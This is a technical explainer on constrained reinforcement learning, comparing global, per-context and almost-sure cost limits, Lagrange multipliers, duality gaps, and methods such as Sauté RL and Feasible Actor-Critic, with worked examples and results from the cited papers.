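| Share of A, B, C | Global λ | λ(A), λ(B), λ(C) | Mean reward, global limit | Mean reward, per-prompt limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 1.5 | 0, 1.5, 4 | 7.58 | 6.08 |
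| 20%, 20%, 60% | 4 | 0, 1.5, 4 | 7.20 | 6.05 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0 | 0, 1.5, 4 | 9.90 | 9.41 |

The policy is also the same in all three rows of the per-prompt solution, and it meets the global limit under every mix because no prompt has an expected cost above 1.5. The plain-sum multipliers do change with the mix. ν(C) is 1.33 in the first, 2.4 in the second and 0.2 in the third.

Tercan and Ozay give a quick way to decide whether to solve the global problem again when the prompt mix changes. The old multiplier is no longer optimal, but by weak duality it still gives an upper bound on the best reward under the new mix. When C grows to 60 percent of prompts, the old multiplier of 1.5 gives a bound of 8.45, while the true optimum is 7.20. In their numerical tests, this bound was the tightest of the three they derived.

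### When runs share later states

The problem no longer splits by context once runs from different starts pass through the same states. Suppose a robot starts equally often in room X or room Y, and both lead to a hall. Reaching the hall has a cost of 1 from X and 0 from Y. In the hall, the robot can take a shortcut with reward 10 and cost 2, or a detour with no reward and no cost. The limit on total undiscounted cost is 1.5 from each room.

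A robot that remembers where it started can take the shortcut 25 percent of the time after X and 75 percent after Y, for a mean reward of 5. But a standard policy depends only on the current state, so it must use the same probability after either start. The limit for X caps that probability at 25 percent, which lowers the mean reward to 2.5.

The multipliers change too. Y's limit now has slack, so λ(Y) = 0. The shortcut earns 5 per unit of cost, but λ(X) is 10 because loosening X's limit lets the robot take the shortcut more often in every run, including runs from Y, and λ(X) includes that extra reward. If only one run in ten starts in X, the best policy is the same but λ(X) rises to 50. So the multipliers are independent of how often runs start in each context only where the problem can be solved separately for each context.

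In both cases, the average multiplier over all runs that reach the hall is 5, which equals the shortcut's exchange rate. A robot that can't tell where it started acts in the hall as if its weight on cost were this average.

In runs from a single starting state, the multiplier stays fixed while the limit changes. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) prove this for long-run averages in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, starting from an example by Moshe Haviv. In the example, an agent may spend at most 12.5 percent of its time in bad states, on average. From its starting state, it has an even chance of entering a region where it spends 20 percent of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where it can choose between $10 and $20 a step. The $20 option puts it in bad states 10 percent of the time.

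An agent that starts at y may take the $20, but one that arrives there from the original start may not, because the average of 20 percent and 10 percent is 15 percent, which is over the limit. Chong and colleagues show that the original policy is optimal at y for a tighter limit of 5 percent, with the same multiplier as at the start. Haviv objected to this because an agent at y knows that it has escaped the bad region. If both states were possible starts with a limit of 12.5 percent each, a policy that sees only the current state would have to take the $10 in both cases.

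The general reason, given in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011), is that an agent under a resource constraint cannot choose its actions in different states independently. Adding resource use to the state restores independence, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of resources. Tercan and Ozay point out that a policy also works for every distribution of start states if it depends on where the run started, but finding one requires solving a separate problem for each start state, which is impractical in large state spaces. Ma and colleagues instead train a multiplier network and evaluate λ at every state they sample from past runs. This treats each visited state as a possible start state, so λ can change in the middle of a run.

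### Infinitely many contexts

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a limit from every state means infinitely many constraints. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on multiplier networks, object to simplifying this by adding up the violations and penalising the total with one multiplier, because that brings back a uniform penalty. They say that policies under a uniform penalty usually become too cautious in safe regions and stay unsafe in dangerous ones.

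With infinitely many contexts, λ(x) may not be finite. In an example from Boero and colleagues, a learner picks one number θ as close to 1 as possible, but θ must not exceed x for any x between 0 and 1. The contexts near x = 0 force θ to be 0. The plain-sum multipliers total 2, all of it at x = 0. That point has probability zero, so dividing by its probability makes λ infinite there. Similarly, in room X, λ(X) is 5/ρ(X), which is finite but grows without bound as X becomes rare.

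A large multiplier on a rare context makes the limit hard to learn from samples. If the learner in the example enforces the limit only at N sampled values of x, its error is at most twice the smallest value in the sample. When x is uniform, this shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If values near zero are extremely rare, it can shrink as slowly as 1/log N.

Boero and colleagues therefore cap the multipliers. They prove that a cap of γ is equivalent to letting the learner exceed any limit with a penalty of γ per unit of excess. The learner then gives up the limit where keeping it would lose the most reward. In the three-prompt example, a cap of 3 changes nothing for A or B. But exceeding C's limit earns 4 per unit and the penalty is only 3, so the model always answers C.

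They also trained a network to predict whether a given team of AI agents would solve a coding task, with a limit on its error for every training example. The tasks came from MBPP and the much smaller HumanEval, and the HumanEval examples ended up with larger multipliers. With capped multipliers, accuracy was 10.0 percent higher on HumanEval than after ordinary training and 0.7 percent lower on MBPP. HumanEval tasks also had higher errors under ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of the difference in multipliers comes from rarity rather than difficulty.

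A multiplier can also grow without bound because the limit is impossible to meet. If even the safest response to a prompt had a cost of 2, above the limit, dual ascent would raise that prompt's multiplier at every update. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows for this by letting λ be infinite. Conversely, in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026), each starting state has its own dual problem, and if that problem is unbounded, no policy can meet the limit from that state.

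### Where strong duality can fail

A per-context limit also has no duality gap when prompts are single-step. With several steps, though, the proof for the global limit relied on mixing occupancy measures, and that step can fail when one policy has to handle several starting points.

The earlier example with two gates shows why. Suppose the robot may start at either gate and follows an equal mixture of two policies, tossing a coin at the start of each run to choose between opening every gate and always giving up. When it starts at the first gate, it opens the second gate every time it gets there. When it starts at the second gate, it opens that gate only half the time. The robot can do both because it remembers the coin toss, but a policy that depends only on the current gate cannot.

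Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the occupancy-measure argument is hard to extend to their setting. They instead assume that expected reward is concave in the policy and that the cost function is convex in it. The gates violate this assumption because their reward is the product pq, which is not concave. Ma and colleagues assume strong duality and report that their multipliers remained informative in complex environments where it may fail.

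A related failure occurs when one policy must meet its limits under several models of the environment. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the set of worst-case occupancy measures can then be non-convex. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) argues that strong duality can fail in this setting.

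Solving the problem separately for each starting state avoids the conflict between starting states. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* proves strong duality for every feasible starting state. The proof depends on the optimal value not jumping when the limit changes slightly.

Having many contexts does more to close the duality gap under a global limit than under a per-context one. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) proves that strong duality can hold with non-convex losses if no single input has positive probability. In the earlier tablet example, with a large population of identical patients and a limit of 2 on mean toxicity, the doctor can give the tablet to half of them and reach the dual value of 5 without randomising. A limit on each patient still leaves the gap of 5 unless the doctor may randomise.

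Neural networks add another gap, which Boero and colleagues bound by how closely the network can approximate mixtures of the predictors it represents. Part of this bound is proportional to the average multiplier, so the guarantee is weakest where the limits reduce reward the most.

### When the two limits agree

The per-context limit allows only some of the policies that the global limit allows. So if the best policy under the global limit already meets the limit in every context, it is also the best policy under the per-context limit. In the three-prompt example, this happens when d is 4 or more, where the model can answer everything. The per-context limit reduces the reward by 1.33 at d = 2 and by 0.5 at d = 3.

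When strong duality holds, the two optimal rewards are equal exactly when some constant can serve as the multiplier in every context. If the constant is zero, the limits do not reduce the optimal reward. If it is positive, complementary slackness requires every context to meet its limit exactly. The three prompts satisfy this condition at d = 0, where the model refuses everything and any weight of 10 or more enforces all three limits.

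The global optimum also solves a per-prompt problem with unequal limits. If a designer allowed an expected cost of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 3 for C, the global optimum would be the best policy, and a single weight of 1.5 would enforce all three limits. If the limit is 1.5 for every prompt, the weights have to differ between prompts.

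## What changes if the limit must hold in every single run?

A per-prompt limit of 1.5 still lets the model answer C half the time, and each of those answers has a cost of 3. Under an almost-sure limit of 1.5, the model has to refuse both B and C every time, because a full answer to either has a cost above 1.5. It can answer only A, so the mean reward falls to 10/3 ≈ 3.33, compared with 6.08 under the per-prompt limit and 7.58 under the global one.

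Randomising the policy cannot recover any of the reward lost to the stricter limit. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study policies whose running total cost must stay within a limit at every moment of every run. When costs are never negative, this is the same as an almost-sure limit on the total. They prove that for every random policy that meets such a limit, some deterministic policy also meets it and earns at least as much reward.

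### Charging only for the excess

A Lagrange multiplier acts on an expected cost, so the almost-sure limit first has to be rewritten as a limit on an expectation. The usual way is to use the rectified cost, max(0, C − d), which is the part of the cost C above the limit d. The rectified cost is never negative, so requiring its expectation to be zero is the same as requiring C ≤ d almost surely.

| Prompt | Reward of full answer | Cost | Rectified cost | Weight above which the model refuses |
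|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | none |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 8 |

Any weight above 8 on the rectified cost gives the best permitted policy, so unlike with the global limit, the designer does not have to find an exact value.

A weight between 4 and 10 on the ordinary cost would also leave only A answered, but only because A's reward happens to be high enough. If A's reward were 3 instead of 10, any weight on the ordinary cost high enough to stop C would also stop A. A's rectified cost is zero, so with that cost A is still answered whatever its reward.

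### When no finite weight is enough

The weight works only if it is at least the largest ratio of extra reward to expected excess that any policy can achieve by breaking the limit. If there are finitely many states, actions, possible costs and steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies to check, and this ratio is finite as long as some policy meets the limit. With continuous choices, the ratio may be infinite.

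Suppose a drug dose a again has benefit 6a − a²/2, but its toxicity is now a(1 + ξ), where ξ is standard normal noise, and toxicity must never exceed 1. Normal noise has no upper bound, so any positive dose will push some patients over the limit, and only a dose of zero is allowed. A dose of 0.2 puts about 3 patients in 100,000 over the limit, and the weight on the expected excess must be about 830,000 to make that dose worse than none. For a dose of 0.1, the weight must be about 5 × 10²⁰. As the dose shrinks, the expected excess falls much faster than the benefit, so under any finite weight the doctor still prescribes a small dose. The limit is probably the mistake here, and a chance constraint would suit the doctor better.

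No policy can have a rectified cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails in both examples and the theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not cover almost-sure limits. A finite multiplier may still exist, as it does for the three prompts, but the designer cannot be sure in advance how large it will be.

That assurance normally comes from a policy with room to spare. Suppose a policy earns R₀ and stays s below the limit, and the best permitted reward is R*. At the optimal multiplier, no policy can score more than R* on the Lagrangian, and this one scores at least R₀ + λs, so

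λ ≤ (R* − R₀)/s.

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) proves this bound for constrained Markov decision processes. When total reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound simplifies to 1/s, which is the form *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses.

Under the global limit, refusing everything gives zero reward and leaves slack of 1.5, so λ can be at most 7.58/1.5 = 5.06. The actual value of λ is 1.5. If the designer instead limits the mean rectified cost and tolerates an excess of 0.01, the bound rises to 341, although a multiplier of 8 is still enough. As the tolerance goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity and stops being informative.

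### A multiplier that can only rise

Dual ascent has a more practical problem with rectified costs. It lowers λ only when there is slack, and rectified costs never leave any. With a step size of 0.6 and a start at zero, λ reaches 2.4 after three updates, when the model stops answering B, and 8.1 after another nineteen, when it stops answering C. The violation is then zero, so λ stays at 8.1.

A neural network rarely converges this cleanly. If it keeps committing small violations, λ keeps growing, because nothing ever reduces it. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) points out that the policy's gradient grows in proportion to λ whenever a violation remains, which makes training unstable. Its alternative, the epigraph form, replaces the multiplier with a budget for the task objective. The algorithm adds this budget to the objective instead of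 multiplying by it, so a large value does not inflate the gradient. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that such a budget is also easier to interpret than a multiplier, which is an exchange rate between quantities that may be hard to compare.

A simpler fix is to divide the whole Lagrangian by 1 + λ. This keeps the gradient bounded without changing the best policy for a given λ, but it reduces the reward's weight to 1/(1 + λ), which is one percent at λ = 99.

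*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested an agent under a constraint it could not meet, never touching the ground. The multiplier grew without bound, the error of the network that estimates future returns diverged, and performance collapsed. Normalising the multiplier kept both the multiplier and the error bounded, but the constraint was still impossible to meet.

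### Two requests and one budget

When costs add up over a run, whether the next action breaks the limit depends on the cost the agent has already accumulated. Suppose an agent receives request A and then request C, with the same rewards and costs as before, and must keep its total cost within the limit in every run.

| Budget | Best behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | answer both | 22 |
| 3 | refuse A, answer C | 12 |
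| 1 or 2 | answer A, refuse C | 10 |

A budget of 4 is enough for both requests. With a budget of 3, answering A would leave only 2, which is too little for C, so the agent turns down A to be able to answer C.

No fixed weight on cost can produce that switch. With a weight below 4, the agent answers both requests. Between 4 and 10 it answers only A, and above 10 it answers neither. A always gives more reward per unit of cost than C, so any weight low enough for the agent to answer C also leads it to answer A. Separate weights for A and C would work for a budget of 3, but the weight on A would have to be lower for a budget of 4.

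If the limit of 3 applied to *expected* cost instead, the agent would always answer A and would answer C two times in three, for a mean reward of 18. A single multiplier of 4 would be optimal. The almost-sure limit lowers the mean reward by 6 because unused allowance in one run can't offset a higher cost in another.

The agent still acts as if cost carried a penalty. The penalty for answering A, which uses one unit of budget, is the reward the agent can no longer get from C. With a budget of 4, the penalty is 0 because the remaining 3 units are enough for C. With a budget of 3, it is 12, which is more than A's reward of 10. With a budget of 2, it is 0 again because 2 units are already too few for C.

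Let V(s, z) be the best future reward from state s with budget z left. Leaving aside discounting and any effect on the next state s′, an action of cost c is worth taking if its reward exceeds V(s′, z) − V(s′, z − c). Where V changes smoothly with the budget, the reward needed per unit of cost is the slope of V, which plays the same role as λ. But V often jumps. In the example, cutting the budget from 4 to 3.99 lowers the best reward from 22 to 12, a rate of 1,000 per unit. McMahan and Zhu prove that such jumps can occur in general, which rules out standard methods such as linear programming.

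When costs are random, the best policy may depend on past costs as well as the starting budget. Suppose the budget is 3 and A costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best policy answers A and then answers C only if A cost nothing, for a mean reward of 16. A policy that ignores A's cost can do no better than answering C alone, for a reward of 12. McMahan and Zhu show that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

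### Sauté RL

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a method for deep reinforcement learning. The method, named from "safety augmented", drops the multiplier and gives the policy the remaining budget as an input. Another approach gives the policy the multiplier itself.

The remaining budget z starts at d, and after each step the environment updates it:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c(s_t, a_t))/γ.

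Dividing by γ accounts for discounting. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 4, a cost of 1 leaves 3. Costs at the next step are weighted by 0.9, so the remaining 3 allows a cost of 3/0.9 ≈ 3.33 at that step, which is the new z. Without discounting, the update just subtracts the cost from the budget.

The next step is to change the reward. The agent receives its normal reward while z is zero or more, and −n at every step once z is negative, where n is a number the designer picks. Because costs are never negative, z stays negative once the budget is overspent, so the penalty lasts until the run ends.

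The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with no constraint. The next z depends only on the current state, action and z, so the pair (s, z) contains everything about the past that matters for future rewards. Bellman's equation therefore applies:

V(s, z) = max over a of [ r̃(s, z, a) + γ E V(s′, z′) ],

where r̃ is the changed reward. Any standard algorithm can learn from it, and the authors implement the method as a wrapper around the environment that leaves the learning algorithm alone.

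The equivalence with the almost-sure limit is exact only when n is infinite. Sootla and colleagues prove that, for any finite n, Bellman's equation holds and some optimal policy depends only on s and z, under mild conditions on costs, actions and transitions. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem. But a computer has to use a finite n, and the theorem does not specify how large n must be.

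How large n has to be depends on how rare the violations are, as it did for the weight on rectified cost. Suppose the budget is 3, A costs 1, and C costs 2 in 99 cases out of 100 and 3 in the other. The almost-sure limit still allows only C, for a reward of 12. Answering both earns 22 but exceeds the budget one time in a hundred. If n is subtracted from the reward once when that happens, the agent will answer both unless n exceeds 1,000.

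### What happened in the experiments

Sootla and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated pendulum that has to swing upright while avoiding a range of angles, with a budget of 30. They trained five policies per algorithm and ran each one 100 times. Three standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) stayed within the budget in every run when they used the wrapper, while their Lagrangian versions exceeded it in some runs. Sootla and colleagues call the wrapped policies safe with probability one, but 500 runs without a violation are also consistent with a true violation rate of about 0.6 percent.

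Safety compensation occurred in a double-pendulum task, where the Lagrangian version of TRPO met its average limit by prioritizing reward from some starting positions and safety from others. The wrapped version stayed within the same limit from every starting position and performed best overall.

The clearest numbers come from training runs on a navigation task, where a simple robot has to get around a hazard to reach a goal, with a budget of 20.

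| Method | Task reward | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no limit | 2.89 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| Limit on the worst runs (CVaR) | 2.90 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 33.02 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An agent with no limit already had a mean cost below 20, so the average limit required no change, even though about one run in ten cost 52 or more. Sauté TRPO nearly eliminated these runs and earned about 6 percent less reward than TRPO-Lagrangian. Its mean cost was 0.19, and at most one percent of its runs had any cost, so those runs cost at least 19 on average, close to the whole budget. The paper also reports a few runs over the limit in this environment.

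In another task, using a robot arm with a cost budget of 10, the 99th percentile of cost was 9.12 for Sauté TRPO and 14.85 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Rewards were nearly the same, but none of the Lagrangian methods had converged, so the comparison somewhat overstates Sauté's advantage.

Removing the penalty made the agent behave like one with no limit. Removing the budget from the agent's state made the double-pendulum agent too cautious, so it left part of the budget unused and earned less reward. The same change did little harm on the single pendulum. Every run there started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given time was similar across runs.

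A large n is better in theory, but making it too large hurt training. On the double pendulum, the mean reward rose from 71.7 at n = 10 to 84.0 at n = 1,000, then fell to 76.4 at n = 100,000. Very large values also brought back occasional violations, which the paper attributes to numerical problems when normal rewards lie between zero and one.

The budget is an input, so a user can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, except that a few runs went over the limit. Training with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 produced safer policies than training at 60 alone.

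The method has drawbacks besides the finite penalty. Each constraint adds a dimension to the state, which can increase the amount of training data needed. Sootla and colleagues did not treat several constraints at once or address violations during training, and they acknowledge that an almost-sure limit is too restrictive for some applications.

### Tightening the budget early in training

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, addresses violations during training. Its method, Simmer, starts with a strict budget and raises it towards the target as the agent learns. The group had noticed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost, perhaps because the agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe.

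One version follows a schedule of reference budgets and adjusts the budget with a controller. If e is the reference budget minus the observed cost, the controller changes the budget by K_P e + K_I Σe, up to a maximum step. The budget therefore loosens when costs are well below the reference and tightens when they exceed it. The other version replaces the schedule with a small learning algorithm that lowers, keeps or raises the budget after each round. The algorithm gets the largest rewards for lowering the budget when the agent is unsafe and raising it when the agent is very safe. On the pendulum, both versions reduced the number of runs over the limit, but both still had a burst of violations at the start.

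The group also tried the method with limits on average cost. In six Safety Gym tasks, the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, and the agents incurred 22 to 30 percent less cost per step over training than with PID alone. Much of this reduction may come simply from the lower early budgets. If the four budgets lasted equally long, their average would be 17.5, which is 30 percent below 25. Final returns were similar in most tasks, but fell from 27.5 to 24.0 in one car task.

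Adding the remaining budget to the state helped even without a schedule. On the pendulum, a Lagrangian agent with the budget in its state almost never broke the average limit, while one without it had trouble converging. A picture in the paper suggests a reason. It shows two safe paths crossing inside a hazard, where a robot needs information about how much of its budget it has used to choose a path that is still safe.

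### Why the exact problem is hard

If an agent knows all its future requests and their costs, choosing which to answer within a budget is the knapsack problem. Each request is an item, its reward is the item's value and its cost is the item's weight. Knapsack is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. McMahan and Zhu use this to prove that finding the best policy under an anytime limit is also NP-hard, even with a single state and two actions. With two or more limits, just finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard.

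The exact method lists every pair of state and running cost that the agent could reach while taking only actions that cannot exceed the budget, then solves the resulting problem without a constraint. The work grows with the number of different running costs. When the cost of each action has few digits, many sequences of actions lead to the same running cost, and the list stays short. With arbitrary costs, the number of running costs can double at every step, and a problem with 15 steps took about a minute.

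Rounding costs down merges similar totals. A method that does this handled 100 steps in about two seconds, earned at least the optimal reward, and exceeded the budget by at most 10 percent. The designer can prevent this excess by running the method with a slightly smaller budget, but then the method guarantees only the optimal reward for that smaller budget. In the example with two requests, reducing the budget from 4 to 3.9 lowers the guaranteed reward from 22 to 12. The rounded and strict methods earned nearly equal rewards in the paper's tests, so the loss is often much smaller than this worst case.

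### Budgets that protect only the average

Tracking a budget does not by itself make a limit hold in every run. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) first estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action, Q(s, a), ignoring reward. It then restricts the agent to actions whose Q(s, a) is within its remaining budget. This separates safety from reward, so there is no multiplier to tune, and the agent can learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

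Subtracting each cost from the budget works if nothing is random. Otherwise, the agent can reach a state where every action would take it over budget. Suppose an action has no immediate cost but leads with equal probability to a state where no further cost is necessary or to one where a cost of 4 is unavoidable. Its expected cost is 2, so a budget of 2 permits it, but an agent that reached the second state would exceed the budget by 2.

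Their solution is to reset the budget according to where the agent lands:

z′ = V(s′) + (z − Q(s, a))/γ,

where V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the new state. In the example, without discounting, the budget becomes 4 in the bad state and 0 in the good one. The average is still 2, so the expected cost stays within the limit, but half of the runs cost twice the limit. The guarantee is therefore the one a global limit gives. It can also be stricter than necessary, because the method excludes some policies that would meet the limit. In a small grid world the loss of reward was slight, and it vanished when movements were no longer random.

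Brahmanage and Kumar tested the method on 38 tasks from a standard benchmark. Its mean cost was 57 percent of the limit in one group of tasks, 67 percent in another and 81 percent in the third. Some evaluations were nevertheless far over the limit. In one task, the mean cost was 79 percent of the limit but the standard deviation was 210 percentage points, which is impossible if every result is between zero and the limit. In a navigation task based on records of ships in the Singapore Strait, the method succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best alternative.

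For agents that run indefinitely, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adds the accumulated violation z to the state. This value rises when the agent exceeds its average allowance and falls when the agent stays below it. The agent receives the reward r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where z′ is the next value of z. The function Φ is flat up to zero, then curves upwards until some point W, and is a straight line beyond it. Its slope is therefore an explicit penalty per unit of further violation, and it depends on how much violation the agent has already accumulated.

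The designer sets the maximum multiplier to 2/s, where s is the slack of some safe policy, and W to the square root of the number of steps. For 10,000 steps and s = 0.5, the multiplier is zero while the accumulated violation is zero or below, 1 when it is 25, and 4 once it reaches W = 100. The cap works because Slater's condition keeps the optimal multiplier at or below 1/s, which is 2 here. An almost-sure limit has no such bound, which is why the target penalty in Sauté RL is infinite.

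Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the accumulated violation and the shortfall in reward grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average violation per step tends to zero. They describe their algorithm as the first computationally efficient one to achieve this for the broad class of problems they study. However, it lets early caution offset later harm, and it requires the designer to know s.

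### Telling language-model agents their budget

Language-model agents work under budgets of tokens, tool calls or steps. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to handle many budgets, telling the agent its total and remaining budget in words at every turn (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*). They note that a single limit on the average across budgets would let an agent exceed tight budgets and compensate by using less of the generous ones. Two of their eleven training objectives therefore learn a separate penalty for exceeding each budget.

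The form of the penalty affects what an agent does when it cannot finish within its budget. If exceeding the budget and failing within it both earn 0, an agent that expects to fail has no reason to stop. Scoring an overrun as −1 makes stopping the better choice. In tests on a coding benchmark and a grid world, the −1 penalty generally kept agents within budget most often. For completing tasks within a given budget, the best method was most often a penalty that grows gradually with the size of the overrun. Combining a learned penalty on how often the agent exceeded the budget with a penalty on the size of the overrun came closest, on average, to the best method at each budget.

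The learned multipliers are capped. In the version based only on how often the agent goes over budget, the multiplier cannot exceed 1, the reward for completing a task. Succeeding over budget therefore never scores lower than failing within it, so an agent with little chance of finishing within budget may still exceed it.

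## How is a separate multiplier learned for every state?

A table can't hold a separate multiplier for each of infinitely many states. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC; Ma et al., 2021) instead uses a multiplier network, which takes a state s and outputs λ(s). All states share the network's parameters, so it can assign a multiplier to a state the robot has never visited. Sharing parameters also makes multiplier networks hard to train.

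### Feasible Actor-Critic, step by step

FAC extends SAC, an algorithm that stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Training alternates between four operations.

1. The robot acts, and the algorithm stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state.
2. The algorithm trains networks called critics. The reward critic Q(s, a) estimates future reward after taking action a in state s, and the cost critic Q_C(s, a) estimates future cost. For a stored step with cost c, the target for the cost critic is c + γQ_C(s′, a′), where a′ is the current policy's action in the next state s′.
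3. The policy moves towards actions with a higher value of Q(s, a) − λ(s)(Q_C(s, a) − d). SAC's usual bonus for randomness is added to this score.
4. The multiplier network's parameters ξ take a step of dual ascent, η(Q_C(s, a) − d)∇λ(s), where ∇λ(s) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to ξ.

Suppose one action in a state has an expected reward of 8 and an expected cost of 14, another has a reward of 5 and a cost of 6, and the cost limit is 10. The policy favors the first action when λ(s) is below 0.375 and the second when it is above. The updates raise λ(s) when the policy takes the first action, which exceeds the limit by 4, and lower it when the policy takes the second, which is 4 under the limit.

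The multiplier depends on the cost critic's estimates. If the critic underestimates the cost of a dangerous state, λ(s) falls there and the policy takes more risk.

Ma and colleagues found that this procedure converged poorly without further adjustments. On their harder tasks, they updated the policy every fourth training step and the multiplier every twelfth, and they did not start training the multiplier until costs were near the limit. They still list oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier's updates as unsolved problems.

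### What the multiplier shows when a car has to brake

Ma and colleagues also use λ(s) to judge which states are safe. Their motivating example is a car that is approaching an obstacle and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². At speed v, its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2 · 5), which is 40 m at 20 m/s. If the car is closer than that, it will crash whatever the policy does.

A simplified version shows how the multiplier behaves. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and picks one constant deceleration a. Passengers prefer 2 m/s², so the reward is −(a − 2)². The cost is the stopping distance, 200/a metres, and the limit is the distance to the obstacle.

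| Distance to obstacle | Best deceleration | λ(s), reward per metre |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 2 m/s² | 0 |
| 80 m | 2.5 m/s² | 0.03 |
| 50 m | 4 m/s² | 0.32 |
| 40 m | 5 m/s² | 0.75 or more |
| 30 m | 5 m/s², but the car still hits the obstacle at 10 m/s | grows without bound |

At 120 m the car can brake as gently as the passengers like, so an extra metre would make no difference. At 50 m it has to brake harder than they like, and an extra metre would let it brake a little less hard. At 30 m the car overshoots by 10 m even under full braking, so λ(s) never stops rising.

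According to Ma and colleagues, a multiplier of zero means the state is inside the feasible region, a finite positive multiplier means it is on the boundary, and an infinite multiplier means it is infeasible. A finite positive multiplier shows only that the limit is reducing the reward, which can happen far from any infeasible state. At 80 m, for example, the multiplier is positive even though the car has twice the distance it needs.

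A multiplier can't reach infinity on a computer, so the method needs a finite cut-off above which it treats the limit as impossible to meet from that state. Ma and colleagues set the cut-off at the ratio of the average gradient of reward to the average gradient of cost, which was about 2 in their navigation tasks. A state where the limit can't be met will pass the cut-off only if training lasts long enough. Once the car is braking fully, a step size of 0.01 adds 0.1 to λ(s) per update at 30 m but only 0.01 at 39 m, where the car overshoots by one metre. A state where the limit can be met may also have a very large multiplier if runs rarely start there, as with room X earlier.

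They argue that the multiplier is more informative than the cost critic, because an estimated cost above the limit could mean either that no policy can meet the limit from that state or that the current policy has yet to improve. The multiplier does have this advantage once training has settled. They also argue that the cost critic is too inaccurate to show whether a limit binds. But the multiplier accumulates the same critic's errors, and many updates partly cancel the random errors but not a consistent bias.

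The evidence that the multiplier indicates whether a state is feasible comes from two selected episodes. In one, λ(s) rose above 2 when the robot faced moving blocks. The robot turned round and waited, the blocks moved away, and the multiplier fell quickly. The multiplier was finite as the robot then steered round a fixed obstacle, and zero near the goal. These values make sense, although a state the robot could escape by waiting may have been feasible all along.

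### Fewer dangerous episodes, for less reward

The main experiments used two Safety Gym tasks and allowed at most 10 percent of steps to be unsafe. Ma and colleagues converted this to a limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 on discounted cost. They counted an episode as dangerous if more than 10 percent of its steps were unsafe. They compared FAC with TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which enforces an average limit within each policy update.

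| Task | Method | Return | Unsafe steps | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | FAC | 17.08 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button | CPO | 25.67 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Point-Button | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.76 | 10.5% | 52 |
| Point-Button | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.48 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car-Goal | FAC | 7.51 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal | CPO | 18.62 | 16.7% | 77 |
| Car-Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.49 | 12.3% | 69 |
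| Car-Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.99 | 9.8% | 47 |

The clearest example of what an average limit permits is PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Goal, where nearly half of the episodes were dangerous even though the mean was just inside the limit.

The table is weaker evidence that separate multipliers caused the improvement. FAC learned with SAC, which reuses old data, while the other methods used TRPO, PPO or, for CPO, a close relative of TRPO, all of which learn only from fresh data. FAC also stayed well below the limit on average cost, while five of the six results for the other methods exceeded it, and a lower average alone makes dangerous episodes rarer. A fairer test would tighten the global limit until both methods had the same average cost and then compare how the costs were spread.

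FAC earns lower returns, as expected under a stricter limit. This contradicts the theorem discussed earlier, that state-wise multipliers earn at least as much reward as a single one. The theorem's proof fails where it averages over states, because that step relies on the faulty lemma. The step requires the optimal value of the Lagrangian to be concave in the state, so that its average is no higher than its value at the average state. The correct lemma makes the value convex, which reverses the inequality.

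In the dual problem, a constant is one of the functions that λ(s) could be, so letting the multiplier vary by state can lower the upper bound on reward but never raise it. When strong duality holds, the same is true of the best achievable reward. The extra flexibility that Ma and colleagues attribute to state-wise multipliers is in the penalty and gives the policy no new options.

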